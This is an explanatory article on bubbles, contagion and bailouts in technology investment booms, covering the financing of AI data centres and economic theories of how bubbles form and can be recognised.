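# Bubbles, Contagion and Government Bailouts in Technology Investment Booms

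## What bubbles, contagion and bailouts are, and where the AI boom stands

A technology investment boom is a period in which firms and investors put money into a new technology much faster than the technology earns it back. Examples include British railways in the 1840s, internet companies and telecom networks in the late 1990s, and artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2023. These booms have often ended in a bust, in which prices fall, building stops, and some of the firms that borrowed to build cannot repay their debts.

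When a technology boom ends, the owners of the failed firms usually lose money first. The losses can then spread to the firms' lenders, to the people who lent to those lenders, and sometimes to taxpayers. In December 2026 the AI boom was still running, and whether it was a bubble remained an open question.

### The basic terms, worked through on one purchase

Suppose a company buys a batch of AI chips for 100 and expects to rent them out for 40 a year. The *fundamental value* of the batch is what it is worth on the income its owner can expect from it. Money that arrives later counts for less, because the owner could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime, so the calculation shrinks each year's income C by a yearly rate r:

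V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

At a discount rate of 10%, three years of rent are worth about 36 + 33 + 30 today, roughly the 100 the batch cost. If a faster chip comes out and nobody rents the old ones after the second year, the batch loses the final 30 and is worth about 70. Stefan Hepp of the University of Chicago's business school wrote in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that faster chips displace the current ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

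A *bubble* is a period in which prices or investment rise well above what fundamental value supports and later fall back. The buyer of the chips may not have bought in a bubble, because 100 was a fair price given what anyone could know before the bad news arrived. The term would fit much better if the buyer had paid 200, with the rent still at 40 a year, in the hope of reselling the chips for 250.

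*Leverage* is the use of borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses on the owner's stake. Suppose the company put in 20 of its own money and borrowed the other 80 (leaving interest aside). If the chips rise in price by 20%, the company can sell them for 120, repay the loan and keep 40, which doubles its money. If they fall by 20%, the sale brings in 80, all of which goes to the lender, and the company loses its entire 20. A buyer who had paid the whole 100 in cash would have lost 20%.

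Once the price falls below 80, the lender starts to lose money as well. At 70, it loses 10. Lenders also use borrowed money, so suppose this one had borrowed 72 of the 80 it lent. It now holds 70 and owes 72, so it fails too, and its own creditors, who may have no direct connection to the chips, lose 2. This is an example of *contagion*, the spread of losses, or of a loss of funding, from one firm or market to others. The loss of funding matters because a lender in trouble tends to stop lending to everybody, including borrowers who have done nothing wrong.

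A *bailout* is government help that spares a firm or its creditors a loss they would otherwise bear. In the example, public money could cover the 2 that the lender's creditors are missing or the 10 that the lender is missing, or it could also save the chips' owner. People call all of these bailouts, though different parties benefit. A bailout can be overt, through direct public money or guarantees, or covert, through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. The cost of a covert bailout is harder to see because no payment appears in a budget. A firm is *too big to fail* when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it.

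That expectation changes behaviour before anything goes wrong. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss, and leverage produces some of it even without government involvement. Suppose the chips, bought for 100 with 20 of the company's money and 80 of the lender's, will turn out to be worth either 140 or 60, with equal odds. Their average value is 100, so the purchase makes no profit on average. But the company keeps 60 in the good case and gets nothing in the bad one, for an average of 30, which is 10 more than it put in. The lender gets back either 80 or 60, for an average of 70, which is 10 less than it lent. A lender who sees this will charge more interest or lend less. A lender who expects the government to make up any shortfall has little reason to do either, and taxpayers then cover the average loss of 10.

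### Who buys what from whom

The AI boom has many more links than one owner and one lender. Six kinds of participant matter most.

| Participant | What it buys or rents | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs, which develop the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Computing power, from hyperscalers and specialist compute providers | People and businesses that use the models; investors supply further money |
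| Hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle) | Chips, servers, buildings and electricity; leases on data centres that others own | Cloud customers, AI labs among them; for Alphabet and Meta, chiefly advertisers |
| Specialist compute providers, whose main business is renting out AI chips (CoreWeave) | Chips, often with borrowed money, and space to run them in | AI labs, hyperscalers and other companies |
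| Chip makers (Nvidia, Broadcom) | Manufacturing and components | Hyperscalers, specialist compute providers, and some AI labs |
| Data-centre developers | Land, construction and power connections, largely with borrowed money | Tenants, under long leases |
| Lenders (bond funds, insurers, pension funds, banks, and the funds that make private loans) | Bonds and loans | Borrowers, through interest and repayment |

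In practice, the firms fit more than one row. Alphabet develops its own models, rents out cloud computing and now sells its own AI chips to other companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed to fund a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta will then rent the buildings. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, and in September 2025 it agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to anyone else.

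Several firms can depend on one contract. When an AI lab agrees to rent computing power for ten years, Hepp pointed out, the provider reports the contract as future business, the provider's lender treats it as evidence that the loan is safe, and the lab owes the rent. If the lab cannot pay, the provider's forecast and the lender's assessment both prove wrong. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, the committee that oversees Britain's financial system called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another. It also found that the market swings of the preceding months had so far spilled over very little, and that British finance had withstood them well.

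### How large the boom is

The usual measure is capital spending, or spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The five hyperscalers spent about $380 billion in 2025, by Chicago Booth's figures, and were on course to spend roughly double that in 2026. Their latest plans fit that estimate. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's tally, which leaves out Oracle. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the four firms' total at nearly three times its level of two years earlier. Most of this is cash paid within the year, but Fitzgerald's tally also counts some long leases, under which a firm uses an asset now and pays for it over several years. The tally leaves out commitments to buy later, which are large. At the end of September, Alphabet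 had future purchase commitments of $924 billion.

How much of the spending the firms can pay for out of their own income depends on their operating cash flow, the cash a business takes in from customers after paying its running costs. The research group Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing at about 23% a year and capital spending at about 70%. If both trends continued, capital spending would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

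Capital spending did catch up with operating cash flow at about that point. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five firms spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centres, in the first nine months of 2026, while their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the same firms had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending.

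The exact date of the crossing matters little. Amazon takes in much of its cash in the last quarter of the year, so a count that stops in September makes the position look somewhat worse than a full year would. Over the twelve months to September, Fitzgerald's four firms still had about $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year before. There is a decline on either count, and Amazon and Alphabet have both said they expect to spend more in 2027.

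The five firms are also in different financial positions. Oracle is the outlier. In its latest financial year it spent $55.7 billion on capital projects and took in $32 billion from operations, according to the Israeli business daily Calcalist. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $42.3 billion of operating cash flow. Microsoft still covered its $39.4 billion of spending with the $58 billion it took in.

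A company can be profitable while its cash flow is negative, and Epoch AI found that all five firms were profitable, increasingly so. This happens because a company that buys $6 billion of servers pays for them at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use them. Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, which would reduce profits by $1 billion a year. If the servers were useful for only three years, the reduction would be $2 billion a year. Reported profits therefore depend partly on an estimate of how long the equipment stays useful. Hepp's point about chips giving way to faster ones every two or three years is directly relevant to that estimate, but it does not refute a six-year life, because an old chip can still be rented out at a lower price long after a better one appears.

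A firm whose spending exceeds its cash flow has to run down its savings, sell new shares or borrow. The hyperscalers have also cut what they return to shareholders, from 27.4% of operating cash flow to 9.3% in a year by Ehsan's account. They have borrowed as well. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. Bonds are the most visible of several layers of debt. This does not mean that the hyperscalers are in financial trouble. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) points out that Meta still held over $82 billion in cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter.

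As long as the firms could pay for everything out of income, their managers could keep building for as long as they liked. Now outside investors can slow the building by declining to fund it, and more of any eventual loss would fall on lenders rather than on the firms' own shareholders.

### Three claims that people often confuse

People who argue about an "AI bubble" often mean different things by the term. Some mean that AI is less useful than its makers claim, others that AI shares are overpriced, and others that borrowers will default on the loans they used to buy chips. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

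Rapid growth in cloud revenue suggests that at least some customers find AI useful. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 39% higher than a year earlier at Amazon's cloud business, 48% higher at Microsoft's and 103% higher at Google's, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results. Not all of that growth came from AI, and part of Google's came from selling chips.

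However useful a technology is, its investors profit only from the share of its value they can keep. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a model, free for anyone to use, that performed nearly as well as the leading American systems. This was good for users, but Hepp listed it among the events that could weaken demand for paid computing capacity. If competition drives prices down far enough, a technology can transform an economy and still earn its builders very little.

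Whether shares are overpriced depends on what investors already expect. Imagine a company that earns 10 a year and is valued at 400 because investors think it will soon earn 20. If earnings reach only 12, the shares could easily halve, even though the company has grown, its product is as useful as before, and it can pay interest of 1 a year many times over. Something similar happened to Alphabet at the end of October 2026, during a wider autumn sell-off. Its shares lost about 12% of their value in the week it reported that cloud revenue had doubled, though investors also had other concerns, including weaker advertising revenue than they had expected. Neither a fall like that nor the rise before it proves whether the old price was right.

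Whether a debt is repaid depends on who the borrower is and when the debt falls due. As Hepp stressed, a lower share price does not by itself make anyone default. A data centre with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its lenders through a stock-market slump, and Meta could probably repay its bonds from advertising revenue even if its AI products disappointed. Conversely, a specialist compute provider might have customers for all its chips and still fail because a large loan falls due when nobody will refinance it. The fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s became indispensable, but many of the companies that first borrowed to build them did not survive to profit from them.

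The three claims are separate but related. If AI turned out to be much less useful than buyers now believe, share prices would fall and some debts would go bad. A steep fall in share prices would also make it harder to raise money by selling new shares, which would matter little to Microsoft but a good deal to a firm that is already spending more than it takes in. The claim about debt matters most to governments, because when borrowers stop paying, the losses pass to lenders, and a government may then have to decide whether to let those lenders fail. Losses to shareholders who overpaid usually don't spread to others in this way.

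## Why investors and firms overspend on a new technology

Shareholders and lenders expect to make money, so a boom that ends in heavy losses needs explaining. Some explanations account for high share prices, which affect spending because a firm with expensive shares can raise money cheaply. Others account for the construction or the debt that finances it. The explanations differ most on whether anybody has to make a mistake for a boom to end badly.

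### Doubt can raise a share price

If a company's dividend grows at a steady rate g for ever, and investors discount future income at a rate r, the long sum that gives a share's fundamental value shrinks to one fraction:

price / next year's dividend = 1/(r − g)

Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year. If they know that the dividend will grow at 5% a year, the share is worth 20 times the dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth 31.25 times the dividend, the average of 12.5 times with slow growth and 50 times with fast growth. The uncertainty raises the price by more than half because fast growth adds far more value than slow growth takes away. Once investors learn the true rate, the price either rises to 50 times the dividend or falls by 60% to 12.5 times. Even if it falls, the earlier price was right given what investors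 knew at the time.

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) applies this reasoning to Nasdaq, the American stock exchange where many of the leading technology companies traded. Its index peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, and had fallen to 1,114 by October 2002. Many of the companies paid no dividends, so the paper uses the ratio of the shares' market value to the firms' book value, which is their assets minus their debts as recorded in their accounts. At the peak, that ratio was 8.55.

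"Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?" (Pástor and Veronesi, 2006) considers a case in which investors expect Nasdaq firms to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than firms on the older exchanges, until competition catches up in about 20 years. Investors also want an extra 3% a year for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Nasdaq's ratio of market value to book value would be 4.87 if investors were certain about the firms' advantage, but uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points raises it to the observed 8.55.

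Some amount of doubt can justify almost any price. In the simple example, widening the range of growth from 2–8% to 1–9% lifts the price from 31 to about 56. Pástor and Veronesi therefore checked whether the doubt needed to explain prices also fit their volatility. The less sure investors are, the more each piece of news should move the price, and doubt of 3.38 points implies yearly price swings of about 47%. The actual figure was 41% in March 2000 and 47% over the whole year. This match supports their explanation, though volatile prices also fit other theories. The explanation is less plausible for some individual companies. It fits Amazon's price and volatility only if investors expected Amazon to out-earn the older companies by about 10 points a year, yet its loss in 1999 was larger than its book value.

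Pástor and Veronesi attribute most of the crash to news about profits. Nasdaq firms' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. Investors who had been very unsure of the long-run advantage would have cut their estimate of it from 3 points to 0.9. That cut would have lowered the market-to-book ratio from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later, close to the actual figure of 3.5.

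Shares can also fall when the technology succeeds. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) starts with a technology that a few small firms are trying out. Its failure would hurt few people, and investors can dilute the risk by holding many other shares, so they ask for little extra return. As adoption across the whole economy becomes more likely, everyone's income starts to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer dilute the risk, so r, the return they demand, rises. In the example, suppose growth reaches the hoped-for 8% but r rises from 10% to 12%. The share is then worth 25 times the dividend, down from 31.25 times when nobody knew whether the technology would work.

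In Pástor and Veronesi's model, the price first rises on good news about the technology and later falls as the risk spreads, and investors never expect the fall. Part of the pattern comes from hindsight, because historians study the technologies that succeeded, which investors could not identify in advance. Pástor and Veronesi found some support in American data. Nasdaq shares became twice as sensitive to movements in the overall market between 1997 and 2002. Railway shares fell 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell 34%. The railway evidence is weak, however, because they could not calculate returns for more than five railway shares in any month before 1848, and because 1857 was also the year of a banking panic.

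Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) inferred that the price-to-earnings ratios of AI shares will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The models do not predict when this will happen or whether the boom will end badly. Alphabet's shares fell in the week it reported strong cloud results, which fits this account, but one company's shares in one week are weak evidence.

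Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model explains only prices. It cannot produce a boom in investment because investors in the model put a negligible amount into the new technology while they learn about it. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledged that firms had clearly overinvested in internet infrastructure in the 1990s, and that irrational investors may have been part of the reason.

### Paying for the right to resell

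Pástor and Veronesi assume that all investors hold the same opinion. Other economists assume that investors disagree and face limits on *short selling*, which means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. In 1977, the economist Edward Miller argued that where short selling is difficult, people who think a share is overpriced can only stay away, so the optimists set the price. A year later, Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that the price can rise above even what the optimists think the share is worth.

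In a simple example, a share will make a single payment of either 100 or nothing in two years. Two groups of investors both think the two outcomes are equally likely, so (ignoring interest) they value the share at 50. Everyone knows that mixed news will arrive next year and that the two groups will read it differently. One group will then value the share at 70 and the other at 30, and each group is equally likely to be the optimistic one. Either way, somebody will pay 70 next year, so it makes sense to pay 70 now, even though nobody today thinks the future payment is worth more than 50. If short selling were easy, the pessimists could sell shares at 70 that they valued at 30, which would push the price down.

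Harrison and Kreps's rule for the price puts this reasoning into one line. In each period,

price today = the highest, across groups, of the expected value of (next dividend + next price)/(1+r)

Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) explain in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* that the next price already includes the value of the right to resell to whoever is most optimistic then, so the value of that right builds up from one period to the next.

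Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, use overconfidence to explain the disagreement among investors that Harrison and Kreps left unexplained. In the 2003 model, everyone sees the same dividends and the same two streams of news, but each group puts too much trust in a different stream. The groups' forecasts cross repeatedly, and the share changes hands each time. The bubble is larger when investors are more overconfident and the business is more uncertain.

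This theory is distinctive in predicting heavy trading, and evidence from the late 1990s supports it. Internet companies never made up more than 6% of the value of the American stock market but accounted for as much as 20% of trading by value. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, also show that the bubble shrinks as more shares become available to trade. Consistent with this, internet companies' share prices tended to drop when their lock-ups (agreements that stop insiders selling for a time after a company lists) expired. Taxing trades would do little to shrink the bubble. In Scheinkman and Xiong's 2002 draft, a tax of just over 1% cut it by only about a tenth, because owners traded less often but made more on each sale.

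### Informed investors who stay in

Short selling internet shares was expensive in the late 1990s, but professional investors who knew the shares were overpriced could still have sold any they owned. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed why each investor might prefer to wait before selling.

Bubbles begin with real good news about a technology, which makes share prices grow unusually fast. At some point that nobody can date exactly, growth in fundamental value slows to its ordinary rate. Enthusiastic investors don't notice and keep the price growing as fast as before. Professionals notice one after another, and none of them knows whether they noticed earlier or later than the others. No single professional has enough money to bring the price down, so it falls only when enough of them have sold.

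Suppose the price grows at 20% a year and fundamental value at 5%. After t years, the share of the price that exceeds fundamental value is 1 − e^(−0.15t), which is 26% after two years. A professional investor who stays for one more month gains about 1.25% over what the money would earn elsewhere, but loses 26% if the crash comes in that month. Staying therefore has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a crash within the month is below about 5%. An investor who believes that most others have not yet noticed the overpricing may well estimate a lower chance than that.

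If professional investors learn about the bubble at sufficiently different times, their selling never bursts it, even after all of them know. The bubble grows until an outside event ends it. The model also implies that minor news can cause a crash, because a public event lets investors coordinate on when to sell.

Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued and held them anyway. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said after the fund's losses. Tiger, a rival fund, refused to buy them and had to close because its returns could not keep up. A manager who avoids overvalued shares may lose clients before prices fall.

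In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the shares that 53 hedge-fund managers reported owning between 1998 and 2000. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions, and are free to bet against shares.) They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. In March 2000, these made up 31% of the funds' shareholdings, against 21% of the market as a whole. The funds had raised that proportion from 16% to 29% in a single quarter of 1999, just before the last steep rise in technology share prices.

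The filings leave out short positions, so the funds might have been betting against the same shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel tested this by measuring how the funds' returns moved with technology shares, and found no sign of such bets. The funds also tended to cut their holdings of individual companies before those companies' prices fell. Their technology shares beat comparable ones by about 4.5% a quarter, but the funds had no such success in other industries.

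This suggests that the managers knew what they were doing, although a fund that was just good at judging technology companies might have a similar record. The funds in the sample owned only about 0.3% of American shares, so their trades cannot show that hedge funds drove prices up. Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu found a similar pattern among larger investors. Several kinds of institutions bought technology shares until March 2000 and then sold heavily, while individuals bought faster than before.

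### Why firms build more than customers need

High share prices make building affordable, but a firm still has to decide to build. Suppose two firms can each build one or two data centres, at a cost of 15 per data centre. Customers will spend 120 in total, and two data centres are enough to serve them all. The firms split this revenue in proportion to their capacity, because customers go wherever there is room. The table gives each firm's profit.

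| | Firm B builds one | Firm B builds two |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds one** | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 25, B earns 50 |
| **Firm A builds two** | A earns 50, B earns 25 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

Firm A earns 5 more by building two than by building one, whatever firm B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build two, even though neither has misjudged demand. Capacity is then twice what customers need, and each firm earns 30. Each would have earned 45 if both had built one, but a firm that built one while the other built two would earn only 25.

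The race can also end in losses even if no one miscalculates. Suppose the 120 is an average, and customers are equally likely to spend 200 or 40. The firms face the same average profits, so they make the same choices. If customers spend only 40, each firm takes in 20 from buildings that cost 30, and loses 10. If each had built only one, each would have made a profit of 5.

A second data centre brings its owner 20 in extra revenue, all of it taken from the rival. If the cost of building, including interest, rose from 15 to above 20, each firm would build only one. Lenders can therefore end the race by charging more, while low interest rates prolong it. The example assumes that total customer spending is fixed, but in practice spare capacity lowers prices and attracts new users.

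Some technology executives have described their choice in similar terms. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told investors that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a different view in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected the industry to overbuild and prices to fall, and was glad to be leasing capacity for 2027 and 2028. The two-firm table omits this option, and a firm that can rent cheaply later loses less by holding back now. Microsoft was still spending heavily on capital projects in late 2026, however. All three executives were justifying their plans, so their remarks are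 weak evidence of their motives.

*Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) models how overinvestment can arise without rival firms, because individual investors worry about being poorer than other people. The investors are rational and dislike risk, but they will later compete for things in limited supply, such as houses, and they cannot trade some of their future income today. If you stay out of a technology that makes your neighbours rich, they will outbid you for a house, whereas nobody outbids you if it fails and you all lose money together. Owning what the neighbours own therefore acts as insurance, and people may accept a poor return in exchange for it. In the model, they can invest so much that the technology's expected return is negative.

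The companion paper, *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2008), applies the idea to securities. Investors in that setting also crowd into risky assets, even when the bubble will probably burst.

Firms may also build because they take other firms' building as information. Suppose a manager's own research suggests that demand will be modest, but nine competitors are breaking ground. The competitors presumably did research too, so the manager reasonably becomes more hopeful and builds, and the next firm then sees ten projects. These look like ten independent judgements, but most of them may rest on the same early reports. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) puts this behaviour into a model of the whole economy. In the model, booms and busts follow when a technology is unproductive but the first information about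 it happened to be too optimistic.

### How borrowing becomes riskier as a boom goes on

Uncertainty about the future can make a share more valuable, but it makes a loan worth less. As with the loan for the AI chips, the owner keeps the gains while the lender shares the losses. The firms in Pástor and Veronesi's 2004 model have no debt, so the model's case for high share prices cannot justify generous lending to the same companies.

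The American economist Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) put debt at the centre. He sorted borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe. Take a company with a debt of 80 at 5% interest:

- In *hedge finance* (which has nothing to do with hedge funds), income covers both interest and repayment. The company owes 4 in interest and 8 in repayment this year, and it earns 15.
- In *speculative finance*, income covers the interest only. The company earns 6, pays the 4, and must replace the whole loan when it falls due.
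- In *Ponzi finance*, income does not cover even the interest. The company earns 2, and has to borrow more or sell something to pay the rest. It survives only if its assets rise in price or its income grows. Minsky's term does not imply fraud.

Minsky argued that good times move borrowers down this list. After several years in which nearly everyone has repaid, lenders accept thinner safety margins, and those who stay cautious lose business. More firms then depend on being able to borrow again, and even a modest shock can push them further down the list. If the company in speculative finance has to replace its loan at 8%, its interest rises to 6.4, more than the 6 it earns. It is now in Ponzi finance, though its business is no worse than before. If lenders then refuse new credit, firms have to sell assets, prices fall, and other borrowers' loans become harder to replace.

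Economists call the turning point a "Minsky moment". In lecture slides, Brunnermeier attributes it to "trivial news", much as in his model with Abreu. He adds that bubbles built on credit do extra damage when they burst because they can weaken the financial system.

Minsky classified borrowers by comparing their income with their debt payments. A hyperscaler that spends more on data centres than it takes in is therefore not in Ponzi finance if it could stop building and still pay its lenders easily, as Alphabet could. The label would better fit a firm that has signed long leases, cannot meet the rent from its revenue, and relies on new investors for the difference.

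The economic historian Charles Kindleberger built on Minsky's ideas in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), which divides historical booms into stages. An outside event, or *displacement*, creates new opportunities for profit; a new technology is a common example. Credit expands and prices rise. In the euphoria that follows, people buy mainly because others have made money. Distress follows, as some insiders sell and weaker borrowers struggle. The last stage is panic, when everybody tries to sell at once. The stages are useful for organising history, and Abreu and Brunnermeier identify the justified early phase of their own model with displacement. But the stages are weak as a theory, because they include no measure of when one has become the next and the list of examples leaves out booms that fade without a panic.

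### Whether a crash shows that anyone was mistaken

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between being wrong and being unreasonable. In Pástor and Veronesi's account, investors after a crash are like someone who took a fair bet and lost. The herding firms' belief turned out to be false, but they formed it sensibly from what they could see. The two firms in the table need not have believed anything false.

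Scheinkman and Xiong's investors trust their own information too much. They do so from the start, and it would be an error even if the price never crashed. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the enthusiasts misjudge what the shares are worth, but the professionals who profit from them do not. A professional who sells too late, as Druckenmiller did, has misjudged when others would sell, not the companies. Minsky mostly blames lenders for mistaking a run of good years for proof that lending was safe.

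The theories also make different predictions about the crash, which may help distinguish them. If prices were reasonable, only comparably large news about profits or risk should bring them down. If professionals were waiting for a signal to sell, almost any public event could trigger a crash. The evidence from 2000 fits both. Profits collapsed by about enough to account for the year's fall in prices. But the index started falling in March, before most of the year's results had been reported, and institutions sold while individuals bought, which is hard to explain if all investors thought alike. Pástor and Veronesi reply that behavioural theories do not explain why technology shares became so much more sensitive to the whole market. In 2009 they acknowledged that irrationality could be part of the explanation.

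Several of these theories could be true of the same boom. Uncertainty about a new technology can raise share prices at the start, disagreement among investors and professional investors who wait to sell can raise them further, and the resulting cheap capital can fund a race to build. For the AI boom, the race deserves the most attention because it can produce too many data centres even if share prices are right and forecasts are sound. Better information would not stop it, since each firm already knows that the others are building.

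## Whether a bubble can be recognised before it bursts

Nobody can observe an asset's fundamental value directly, because it depends on future income. Identifying a bubble while prices are still rising therefore requires a forecast, and economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can make one reliably.

### Fama's challenge

Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2013, thinks nobody has managed to recognise a bubble before it burst. In his prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2013), he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, a boom followed by a crash is a bubble only if somebody could have predicted the crash with a systematic rule.

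Fama is unimpressed by people who predicted the last crash, because journalists seek them out afterwards and nobody checks their other predictions. According to WABE's *What’s A Bubble?*, he would be convinced if Robert Shiller, who shared the Nobel prize with him and had warned of the dot-com and housing bubbles, could predict the next ten. Shiller thought he probably could, if he lived long enough. But even Shiller was early when he drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, since they doubled before they fell.

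A bubble can also exist without producing the low average returns that Fama's test requires. Suppose a share costs 100 more than its fundamental value, everybody knows this, and the excess has a 10% chance of vanishing each year. Investors who want a 10% return will still hold the share if the excess grows to 122 whenever it survives, because 90% of 122 is about 110, which gives them that return on average.

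### What followed 40 industry booms

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested whether a bubble can be recognised before it bursts, using American share prices from 1926 to 2014, sorted into 48 industries. They defined a *run-up* as a gain of at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and compared with the whole market. The industry also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which excludes mere recoveries from a slump. A *crash* was a fall of at least 40% from any later high within the next two years. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 were followed by a crash.

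The odds of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up. Greenwood and colleagues found much the same in 31 other countries, using data mostly from 1996 onward.

| Gain over the previous two years | US industries that then crashed | Foreign sectors that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any (all periods) | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

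Yet Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after an American run-up, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the 19 others gained 46%, so the overall average was almost exactly zero. The market as a whole did no better. Health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. Even the industries that crashed rose by another 30% on average beforehand, so anyone who bet against them immediately after the run-up would have taken large losses first. Returns did look worse after gains of 150%, but that finding is based on only 15 run-ups.

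Other information improved the forecasts. Run-ups were more likely to end in a crash if prices had become more volatile, if the rise was accelerating, if firms were issuing more new shares, and if young firms had gained more than old ones. In the American data, sales growth did not help distinguish run-ups that crashed from those that did not, so rapidly growing revenue was no sign that an industry's shares were safe.

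The forty run-ups also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because four belong to the dot-com boom and several others to 1929. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2024 and with a separate set covering 1871 to 1938. They confirmed the result for average returns. But they found that both a crash and another boom were more likely than usual after an industry's stock prices had doubled in a year, whereas Greenwood and colleagues had found that further booms became somewhat rarer as run-ups got larger.

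If Goetzmann and colleagues are right, a boom is a sign of volatile prices ahead. Shareholders may reasonably accept that risk, but lenders have less reason to because they share in the losses but not the gains.

### Testing for explosive prices

Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, looked for bubbles in the shape of the price path itself. In an ordinary market, the size of next month's price change has little to do with how high the price already is. In a bubble that feeds on itself, like the excess that had to grow by 22% a year, a higher price leads to a larger rise. The test has three steps:

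1. Take a stretch of months and estimate how the change in the ratio of share prices to dividends depends on its level the month before. A negative relationship means the ratio drifts back towards normal, while a positive one means it is growing explosively.
2. Repeat this for many different starting and ending months, and keep the strongest sign of explosive growth. A single test of the whole period could miss a bubble, because a boom and its collapse together look like a return to normal.
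3. Compare the result with those from simulated prices that wander at random. If it is larger than 95% of them, count it as a signal.

An analyst can run the test each month using only the data available by then, so it can serve as a real-time warning. Applied to American shares since 1871, it identifies the booms that preceded the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2000, among others.

The test does not show why prices are growing explosively. Expected profits might be growing that way too, or investors might be paying for uncertainty, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model. Nor does it predict when the boom will end or how far prices will fall. A January 2025 study by Awartani and co-authors, whose abstract appears in The Capital Spectator's *Bubble Beliefs*, identified bubbles in leading American AI shares between 2020 and 2022 and again after 2023. Many of those shares fell sharply in 2022 and later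 rose far above their old highs, so an investor who sold for good at the first signal would have missed the later gains.

### Technologies with and without bubbles

Price tests cannot explain why some technologies produce bubbles and others do not. For that, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a book that shares its title with Abreu and Brunnermeier's paper, compared 88 technologies over 150 years. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

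- Nobody knows how, or for whom, the technology will make money.
- Investors can buy *pure plays*, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology. The University of Maryland's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* gives the example of Tesla, as against General Motors, for electric cars.
- A persuasive story leads many people to the same optimistic belief.
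- Inexperienced investors are buying.

Radio met these conditions in the 1920s. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading manufacturer and broadcaster, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 by 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that the price, adjusted for dividends, did not regain its 1929 level until the 1960s, when most of the company's money came from television.

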